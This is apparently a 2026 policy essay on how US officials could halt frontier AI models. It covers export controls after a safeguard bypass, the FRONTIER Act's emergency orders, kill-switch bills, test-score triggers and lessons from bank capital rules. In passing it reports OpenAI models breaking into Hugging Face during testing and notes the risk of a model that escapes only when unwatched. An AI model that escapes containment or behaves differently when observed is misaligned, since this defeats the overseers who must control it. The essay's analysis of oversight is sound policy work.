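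The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against that, since officials also held back a model from a company they had no dispute with. But they made a request to OpenAI before its launch and issued an order to Anthropic after its launch. The difference might reflect the Amazon report, the political dispute or the timing. If the government had published a threshold and both models' scores, outsiders could at least have checked whether it treated similar models alike.

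The framework that might have answered such questions is still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had completed it in August but not released it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (see the index described in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). It withheld them despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

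There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA could help an attacker. But Protect Democracy had also asked for the framework's legal authority, which could be published without helping anyone cheat on the tests, and for the documents identifying the trusted partners.

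### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. He had made the argument at greater length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps give the administration control over the standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. In his account, Anthropic's experience is an implicit threat that leads other companies to agree to "voluntary" requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.

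*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

The official's denial may be legally accurate, since the order does not require developers to ask permission before releasing a model. But a developer that has watched a competitor's main product disappear on a Friday evening has a strong reason to ask. Conner's evidence consists mainly of one order and one request, and OpenAI might have cooperated without the threat, since it described the limited release as the best path to a wider one. Still, Altman's phrase "bad news" suggests that the company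 was not acting freely.

If the June controls are a form of licensing, developers have the burdens of a licence without the usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and reasons for any refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the controls "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and the worst version of a licensing regime. Conner also worries about favouritism, since officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

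Secret discretion also changes how companies can game the system. They cannot train a model to just below a threshold they do not know, but they can lobby officials, hire people with connections, or show the government a flaw in a competitor's model and hope it reacts as it did in June.

### The case for acting first

Just Security offers the best defence of the controls, which is that Commerce may have had no other tool and may be limited to one-off private directives unless the government accepts wider safety regulation of AI. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

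On 12 June officials knew that a model with exceptional hacking abilities was publicly available behind filters and that a credible company had got past one of them, but not how much the bypass exposed. No compute threshold would have alerted them, and California's list of incidents did not cover the problem, because nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs Anthropic and its customers $20 million a day and that experts need three days to test the bypass. If the bypass is serious, there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers use it in those three days and cause $5 billion in damage. The shutdown then costs $60 million, and it prevents an expected loss of $500 million if the bypass is serious. It is worth ordering if the chance of a serious bypass exceeds

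60 / 500 = 12 per cent.

An official could reasonably have believed that on the first evening. Suppose the tests then find that weaker models can do the same things, and the chance of a serious bypass falls to 1 per cent. Another three days of shutdown would still cost $60 million but would prevent an expected loss of only $5 million. The defence therefore supports an order that expires within days unless officials produce better evidence. The actual controls had no reported end date and lasted 18 days. The FRONTIER Act would allow such orders only under a single statute.

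Even if a pause was justified, it needed a different legal tool. As written, the letter allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 while barring foreign researchers at Anthropic who could have helped fix it. It worked as a safety measure only because the company could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked every customer's passport could have kept selling the model to Americans without fixing anything.

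### Which metric would have been crossed

With a bright-line trigger, Anthropic could have known in advance what would lead to a shutdown. But most of the plausible triggers would have produced a different outcome.

| Possible trigger | Would Fable 5 have crossed it? | When? | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations of training compute | Probably | During training | Transparency duties, no suspension |
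| California's list of incidents | No | Never | None |
| The NSA's hacking threshold | Probably, if testers switched off the classifiers | Before release, had the threshold existed | Up to 30 days of voluntary review |
| A bypass that opens a wide range of hacking abilities | No known case by 30 June | Not by then | None |
| Any bypass that reveals a software flaw | Yes | By 12 June | Suspension, but probably for most other models as well |

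Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed how much compute it used to train Fable 5. Even if the total exceeded 10^26 operations, other developers' models had already passed that figure, so compute alone was no reason to stop this one in June. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even if the rule had stayed in force, it would not have covered ordinary users of Fable 5, who never receive the weights.

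A hacking threshold would have been more relevant, but crossing it would have led to a review before release, much of which had already taken place. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Amazon researchers' technique still caused alarm three days after launch. Testers might have found it with another month, though Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model against every bypass.

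That is also why a trigger based on any bypass at all would cover too much. Anthropic warned that this standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases across the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has started drafting a way to rate how serious a bypass is. The draft uses four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
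- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

The companies have proposed no score at which a government should act, and a careless formula would give bad results. Suppose a law required regulators to score each criterion from 0 to 10 and suspend a model when the total reached 20. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools (0) and works for only one kind of attack (2), but succeeds at the first attempt (9) and is widely available online (10), would score 21. Regulators would have to suspend the model even though attackers had gained nothing. To avoid this, legislators could also require a minimum score for what the bypass adds to existing tools, whatever the total. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would not have met that minimum, and Fable 5 would have stayed available.

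An official would still have needed an independent tester to compare the model with others over a weekend. Anthropic claimed on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, but a government can hardly rely on the developer's word. Commerce could prepare such a test in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control in the export list's category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know the threshold.

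Such a control would cover the danger officials had in mind in June, but it could easily have missed the one that emerged a month later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone having to trick them past a safeguard.

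## The FRONTIER Act: what an official must show to halt a model

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would give the Commerce Secretary a power designed for halting AI models. The bill would also set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) names Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as the sponsor. The five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, also a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

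Congress had not enacted the bill by early December. In mid-September, President Trump still opposed regulation and Congress was far from consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, the same team's *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports. Unpassed bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The July text is still worth close study because it sets out step by step how an official could halt a model.

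### Who is covered

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the usual figure of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It sorts developers by their own and their affiliates' revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main duties the tier adds |
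|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and on incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The spending test narrows the gap that California's revenue test leaves for well-funded startups. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money would count as large once its sales over three years passed $50 million. A startup with no sales would remain in the lowest tier, because each higher tier requires minimum levels of both spending and sales.

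The Secretary could use the emergency power against a company of any size that has trained or started to train a frontier model. But the Secretary could suspend only a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt, however dangerous it was.

As a partial exception, an order also applies, unless it says otherwise, to any model that someone bound by it later trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid a suspension by distilling the suspended model into a small one, though the order would not cover a small model finished before it was issued.

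### Thresholds that only go up

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best separates the models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are mostly reasons to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the lowest of the published estimates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when the bill becomes law will take about 1.1 × 10^25 by the first review. An Under Secretary applying the criterion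 might conclude that the threshold should fall by a factor of nine, but would have no power to lower it.

Raising the compute threshold would also shrink the emergency power, because the reporting rules and the emergency power use the same definition. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 to spare outdated models the paperwork, the Secretary could no longer suspend models between 10^26 and 10^27. A model can be too ordinary to justify regular reports and still need to be stopped if something goes wrong, so it would make more sense to let the reporting threshold rise and keep 10^26 for emergency orders.

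Allowing only increases would assure small companies that no official could bring them under the law without a new vote in Congress. SB 1047's fixed dollar figures gave the same assurance, with a similar drawback.

### "Present or impending"

The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. A full finding therefore has several parts:

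- the model's training used more than 10^26 operations;
- the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- it would do so by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control;
- the risk is foreseeable and material;
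- the risk is present or impending.

An official could look up only the compute figure. The second item also contains numbers, but they describe a disaster that has not happened, so the Secretary would have to prove a forecast.

The last item may be a weaker requirement than it seems. Read literally, a "present" catastrophic risk is one that exists today, even if the disaster itself is years away. A model that could help somebody build a weapon by 2030 might qualify now. A court could instead hold that "imminent" must mean that the harm is close, because the word would otherwise be redundant. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would probably settle that question themselves, so neither the Secretary nor the developer could be sure what the power covers until a court ruled.

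The word "material" is just as open to interpretation. The bill sets no probability threshold, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths is material.

The June dispute shows how hard the third item could be to apply. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers, which would help the company argue that the assistance was "publicly available". But the bill's separate exclusion for information that anyone can already find applies only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A competitor's chatbot could therefore count as a public source under the third item but not under the exclusion.

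### From referral to courtroom

Suppose the bill is law and, in March 2028, a very large developer's verifier becomes alarmed about a model. The Secretary acts within days, and the developer waits until the deadline to request a hearing.

| Date in 2028 | Step | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Its own professional judgement |
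| By 4 March | The verifier refers the matter to the Secretary, within 72 hours | Nothing further |
| 6 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | A "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk |
| By 9 March | The Secretary sends the order to Congress | The preliminary basis for it |
| By 16 March | The developer applies for a hearing | Nothing |
| By 15 April | The Secretary rules on the application after the hearing | The Secretary must demonstrate "adequate evidence" |
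| 17 April | The Secretary issues a final order | A written finding, with facts and reasons |
| 18 April | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | That the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful |
| 16 July | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it | For renewal, a new finding on current facts |

Only very large developers must have a verifier, and they choose and hire their own. The 72 hours run from the verifier's determination, so a hesitant verifier can delay the deadline by taking longer to reach one. But verifiers have a strong reason to raise problems, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning.

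The Secretary can act without a referral. Incident reports might come first, because the bill drops California's condition that a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is injured. Developers must report within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An event like the Hugging Face hack would almost certainly have to be reported as a loss of control. Halting the models would require more, since *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on a risk of catastrophe. The same post warns that a developer under pressure to report every escape could end up with a model that tries to escape only when nobody is watching.

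#### The provisional order

The Secretary can issue the first order without a technical assessment. Before the order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing that the risk is too imminent to allow them. The order can cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or channels.

The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so the one in the example would lapse on 20 April. A developer can shorten it slightly by applying for a hearing sooner. If it applies on 7 March, the Secretary must rule by 6 April, and the order lapses seven days later, on 13 April. If the Secretary never rules, no final order can follow, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

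At the hearing, the developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on. That would be an improvement on June, when officials presented their evidence to Anthropic only verbally. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* stresses that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, but that burden is probably light. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", and federal procurement rules, which use the phrase for suspending contractors, define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary, who issues the order, also picks the hearing officer and makes the final determination.

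#### When a judge can look

No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. In the example, a judge could first consider the evidence on 17 April, 42 days after the model went offline. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, under the bill's wording no court ever reviews it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a single provisional order could have covered them with almost four weeks to spare.

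The exception covers claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that thought an order was punishment for a political quarrel would have trouble using the exception, because its complaint would concern one order rather than the law itself. A judge might hear the case anyway, because courts are reluctant to read statutes as barring constitutional claims altogether.

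If a developer sues over a final order, the court must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit. The court's review is deferential, and the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. An order can be renewed any number of times, but each renewal needs fresh findings and the developer can challenge it. A company that defies an order faces civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defies one faces up to ten years in prison.

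These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to restrict a model on a different ground. The June letter cited an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could send a similar letter and argue that it was not based on catastrophic risk. The bill partly addresses this by covering actions that rest on catastrophic risk "in whole or in substantial part". It also lets the developer sue immediately, though the developer would then have to prove the official's real reason.

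### Three other ways to divide the decision

On the day Obernolte introduced his bill, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Senate negotiators were working on a third approach by September, and in October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

| Proposal | Who decides | What the government must show | What the proposal leaves open |
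|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, first by preliminary determination and later by written finding | How large a risk is "material" and how much evidence is "adequate" |
| Kill switch bill | Department of Homeland Security | An emergency, such as a loss of control | Which companies, models and incidents count |
| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | That the model is unsafe | How much power the government gets and who runs the tests |
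| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | How to word its override of state laws |

The kill switch bill leaves its definitions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Developers won't know whether the law applies to them until the agency finishes those definitions. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before acting, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Ignoring a shutdown order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

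The House kill switch bill also requires companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so an order to halt a model would be of little use if the developer lacked the means to carry it out.

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face hack as a reason for the bill. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. If the exclusion is in the statute, the agency could not fix this gap by regulation. Congress could limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test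 environment.

The Senate draft was the least settled of the four, and its negotiators, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. A duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe would bring back much of SB 1047's approach, and the draft would add an official who could stop a release.

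Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft also would not require its outside evaluators to hold a licence.

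Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the evidence is ready. In June, however, officials would have had to go before a judge on a Friday evening with one company's report of a bypass and no independent measurement of how much it exposed. After that experience, Anthropic has an obvious interest in a rule that requires officials to go to court. The rule would also have kept a useful model available to the public if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but if it was wrong, attackers could have kept using the model while the government prepared its case.

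The FRONTIER Act places the burden of uncertainty on the developer for the first six weeks, while Anthropic's draft leaves it with the public until a judge is persuaded.

### Does a metric make the case easier to prove?

Supporters of fixed triggers can argue that a metric solves this problem. If an official had to show only that a score exceeded a published figure, they could persuade a judge quickly, without forecasting a catastrophe.

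That is plausible for a law like Anthropic's draft, where an independent judge has to be convinced before anything happens. It is much less plausible for the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary can already act on a preliminary determination without a technical assessment, and no court can interfere. A metric can hardly reduce a burden that light. It might help six weeks later, when the Secretary has to write a finding that will survive a lawsuit.

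A metric can also add to what an official must show. An order can apply only to a model that meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the official must establish that too, and every model below the threshold is protected. The bill's only provision for other measurements also adds to the burden. If the Secretary has "published methods" that bear on a finding, the Secretary must apply them and write a technical assessment before making the finding. A Secretary who has published no such methods can skip this step. The bill therefore gives officials a reason not to publish a test, although publication would help developers know what to expect.

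A threshold makes the official's job easier only if crossing it is enough by itself to justify some action. A presumption can give the threshold that effect without making the result final.

### A sketch of the clause

Congress could add a clause along these lines to the emergency section:

1. The Secretary may publish a test of 50 hacking tasks, with the number of attempts, the tools and the pass mark fixed at least 90 days before its first use. The tasks themselves stay secret.
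2. If a model completes 40 or more tasks, in a form that its users can reach, the law presumes that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. On that presumption alone, the Secretary may suspend the model for up to ten days.
4. The developer can end the suspension early by showing that the tester did not follow the published method, that the model no longer reaches the mark, or that other available models score as high.
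5. After ten days the Secretary needs the ordinary finding, and the score counts only as one piece of evidence. A score below 40 does not count as evidence that a model is safe.

The Secretary would still have to prove that the tested model was the one in use, that the tester followed the method and that the score was at least 40. The clause would give the Secretary ten more days to prove the hardest parts of the ordinary finding: how many people might die, whether anybody was planning an attack, how likely it was to succeed, and whether the danger was "material" and "impending".

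If this clause had been in force on 12 June, testers could have run the 50 tasks through the Amazon researchers' bypass over a weekend. If the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic maintained, the model would have refused or failed most of the tasks and scored well below 40. If it unlocked the model's full hacking ability, the score would have been high. The test would have measured roughly what the two sides were arguing about, but only because of the words "in a form that its users can reach". With every safeguard switched off, several developers' best models might pass 40, and the Secretary would learn nothing about the bypass from the score.

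#### What moves to the developer

The developer would have to produce the evidence instead of the government. That is partly fair, because a large developer knows its model better than the government does and has the staff to test it, as Anthropic did after the June shutdown. A small startup might not have anyone who could test its model in ten days.

The presumption's effect depends on what the developer has to prove. Suppose that after three days the evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. The suspension would fail if the Secretary had to prove that danger was more likely than not. It would also fail if the developer had to prove safety to the same standard, because safety is 70 per cent likely. At that standard, shifting the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced or nobody has any yet. There is often no evidence on the first day, so a presumption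 can still give the Secretary a few days.

If the developer must instead provide "clear and convincing" evidence, which lawyers sometimes put at about 75 per cent, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous stays suspended, because the chance that it is safe is only 70 per cent. This makes the clause much stronger, but it will also halt many more harmless models. For a ten-day order, the lower standard of proof seems better.

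The defence that other models score as high lets every competitor cite a dangerous model once one company has released it. The Secretary could then respond only by suspending all the models together, a far bigger decision than the one the clause was meant to speed up. Without the defence, though, the Secretary could single out one of several companies with equally capable models, as some observers think happened in June.

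### Wrongful shutdowns

Any test will sometimes flag a harmless model. If dangerous models are rare, most of the models that even a good test flags can be harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 out of every 100 new models are dangerous enough to justify a suspension. The test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. On average it flags

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 dangerous models and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 harmless ones.

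About 73 per cent of the suspensions would then be wrongful. At the $20 million a day assumed earlier for Fable 5, a ten-day suspension costs $200 million, and all 6.7 suspensions cost $1.34 billion. The suspensions are justified only if stopping each dangerous model for ten days prevents more than about $740 million in expected harm. If each suspension lasted 45 days, the harm prevented per dangerous model would have to exceed $3.35 billion. A presumption based on an imperfect test should therefore support only a short order, though an official with better evidence may need a longer one.

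A high share of wrongful suspensions is not enough reason to reject the clause, because officials acting on judgement also make mistakes, and nobody has measured how often. The clause would add to the Secretary's discretionary power rather than replace it, so the total number of wrongful shutdowns could fall only if officials came to rely on the test instead of their own judgement. They might do so if courts reviewed orders against low-scoring models more strictly. But the last part of the clause bars courts from treating a low score as evidence of safety, and removing that part would let a developer use a hacking test to defend a model that was good at designing biological viruses. A better version would give a low score some weight, but only against an order based on hacking.

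### Arguing about the score

Replacing a forecast with a score does not end the dispute. The developer will now argue about the score.

Suppose a model has a 78 per cent chance of completing each task under the published method, and the tasks are independent. It will complete 39 on average, one short of the mark, but by chance it will complete 40 or more on about 44 per cent of runs. An official who can run the test three times and use the best result will reach the mark about 83 per cent of the time. The clause therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance, or the official can game the trigger as easily as a developer can.

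A developer could also object that the tester used an old version of the model or gave it tools that ordinary users do not have, or that the tasks had leaked into the model's training data, so that it remembered the answers. If only a few experts could reproduce the bypass, the developer could dispute whether it was "in a form that its users can reach." Each of these questions is narrower than whether a catastrophe is impending, and technical staff could settle most of them from the test logs. Some would still take more than ten days, and the suspension would end before anyone knew whether it had been justified. The clause should therefore also bar a second suspension based on the same score.

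A developer that expected the test could also train its model to refuse anything resembling a hacking exercise. The model might then score 20 while remaining just as useful to an attacker who phrased the request differently. Keeping the tasks secret would make this harder, but the developer would then have more trouble contesting the score. Its lawyers would need access to the tasks under a confidentiality order, and the government would have to replace any task that leaked.

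The test would also become outdated as models improved. The Secretary could publish a harder one, but the old one would stay in use during the 90-day notice period.

Under the clause, the Secretary "may" suspend a model, so a Secretary who was friendly with the developer, or afraid of its customers' reaction, could ignore a score of 50. Congress could write "must" instead, as it has for bank supervisors when a bank's capital falls too low. Given the numbers above, the Secretary would then have to halt 4.9 harmless models for every 1.8 dangerous ones, including any that staff already knew the test had flagged by mistake.

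## Bank capital ratios: a mandatory trigger with a long record

American bank supervisors have worked under a mandatory trigger since the early 1990s. A bank's *capital* is what its owners would have left after it repaid its depositors and lenders. When capital falls below set fractions of the bank's assets, the supervisor has to act. The AI triggers are too new to have much of a record, but hundreds of banks have failed since the capital rule took effect, so researchers can check what it achieved.

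### Why Congress limited discretion

In the 1980s, supervisors used their own judgment about when to close a weak savings bank, and they let many failing ones stay open. Deposit insurance made this easy because insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money. An insolvent bank could keep taking deposits and make risky loans in the hope of winning back its losses, and the insurance fund paid if those loans went bad too. Supervisors also had a reason to wait, since closing a bank would bring immediate complaints and the bank might still recover.

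Commercial banks had similar problems. For GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), congressional auditors examined 72 cases of banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. Regulators could choose from many enforcement actions but preferred to work with banks informally. According to GAO's related testimony, *Bank Supervision*, regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. The auditors proposed a "tripwire system" that would require prompt and forceful action.

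In December 1991 Congress adopted *prompt corrective action*, which requires increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls. Using capital as the trigger had a known weakness from the start because, according to testimony, most capital problems resulted from earlier trouble with a bank's assets, earnings or management. Congress addressed those earlier problems in a companion section that lets regulators act when a bank misses safety standards other than capital. GAO later found that regulators had made little use of that section.

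### Five categories

The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Banks and Banking*, creates five categories and leaves most of the figures to regulators. The table shows the simplest ratio, capital divided by total assets, with the figures in force when GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) was published. Other ratios give more weight to risky assets, and falling short on any one of them puts a bank in a lower category.

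| Category | Capital as a share of assets, 2011 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Less than 4% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or the dismissal of managers |
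| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure within 90 days, unless regulators document a better course |

*Tangible equity* is roughly a bank's capital minus assets, such as goodwill, that nobody could sell to repay depositors. The regulator normally closes a bank by appointing a receiver, who takes control of the bank and sells or liquidates it.

The regulator can depart from the 90-day rule if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees and the regulator documents why another course would be better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank's tangible equity is still too low, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell to 2 per cent, the regulator must appoint a receiver. Even then, the bank can stay open if it has positive net worth,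 is following its plan, has sustainable earnings and is reducing the share of its loans that are bad. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect it to fail.

So officials keep some discretion, but they have to justify leaving the bank open, whereas officials under the FRONTIER Act would have to justify halting a model.

Regulators can also treat a bank more strictly than its ratio requires if they find, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that it is in an "unsafe or unsound condition". This standard is open-ended, but regulators can use it only to act earlier. They may therefore intervene in a badly run bank even when its ratio is high, though they are not required to.

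### What the ratio settles

Suppose a bank starts with $1 billion in assets and then loses money on its loans. All its equity is tangible, and its deposits stay the same.

| $ million | At the start | After $25 million of losses | After $42 million of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 850 | 825 | 808 |
| Bonds and cash | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total assets | 1,000 | 975 | 958 |
| Deposits | 940 | 940 | 940 |
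| Equity | 60 | 35 | 18 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 6.0% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

Under an "unsafe or unsound" test, the managers of the bank in the last column could argue that property prices will recover, that a buyer is interested or that the new chief executive needs time, and the supervisor could hardly prove them wrong. Under the ratio, the supervisor needs only two numbers, $18 million and $958 million, and the 90 days begin. The managers' arguments then matter only if they seek an exception.

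With a ratio as the trigger, officials don't have to agree on the bank's future, but someone still has to decide what its loans are worth today. A bank that reports losses of $30 million instead of $42 million shows equity of 3.1 per cent and is merely undercapitalised. The disputed $12 million is about 1.4 per cent of the original loans.

### The failures of 2007 to 2010

Few banks failed in the decade before the financial crisis, so the crisis was the rule's first serious test. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without entering the three lowest categories.

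The law aims to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund. All 270 failures caused losses, with a median of 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. The median for the 25 banks that had not gone through the process was 29.1 per cent. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower among those that had, a difference that could be due to chance.

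Those losses also show how inaccurate the reported ratios were. If the bank in the example closes with $958 million in reported assets and costs the fund 27.7 per cent of that, the fund loses about $265 million, having repaid depositors $940 million and recovered only $675 million. Part of that loss is the cost of selling loans in a crisis, but a bank with a true cushion of 1.9 per cent should not have produced a loss nearly that large.

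The process was also meant to work in stages, but many banks went through them too fast. Of the 270 that failed, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first entered the process. Nearly half of the 270 failed after two quarters or less below the minimum. Bank regulators told GAO that the system was not designed for such a sudden economic decline.

Other signs of trouble appeared earlier. In the first quarter of 2008, seriously overdue loans and repossessed property made up 4.5 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with about 1.3 per cent at healthy ones. GAO used such indicators to build a statistical model, which put the average chance of failure within a year at about 20 per cent for the banks that failed without triggering the process, against 3 per cent for healthy banks. Capital is a *lagging indicator*, which changes only after the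 problem is well advanced. A borrower stops paying first, and the bank's capital falls when the bank records the loss.

Discretion did not clearly work better, because supervisors often waited even when they knew a bank was in trouble and had the power to act. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 per cent had been put on a watch list within the two years before they failed, typically about 21 months ahead. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action outside the capital rule until their last 180 days. Supervisors acted faster later in the crisis.

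### Whether the rule saved time or money

GAO's comparison cannot show what would have happened without the 1991 law, because all 295 failed banks were subject to it. It also leaves out banks that avoided trouble by keeping extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, a practice FDIC officials told GAO was common. Regulators mentioned other benefits that are hard to measure. The 90-day deadline gives the FDIC time to find buyers, which its officials say brings higher bids, and helps state regulators close a bank when they are under pressure to keep it open.

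*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides better evidence on delay. Federal and state examiners took turns inspecting many smaller banks, and federal examiners tended to be stricter. Which of them was in charge early in the crisis was close to chance, but it affected how strictly supervisors treated the bank for the rest of the crisis. The paper could therefore compare similar banks under stricter and more lenient supervision.

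Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, against an average chance of 3.4 per cent. Strict supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner, and the failures cost the insurance fund around 9 per cent less relative to the banks' assets. But the stricter treatment also reduced lending during a recession, including types of lending with relatively few defaults.

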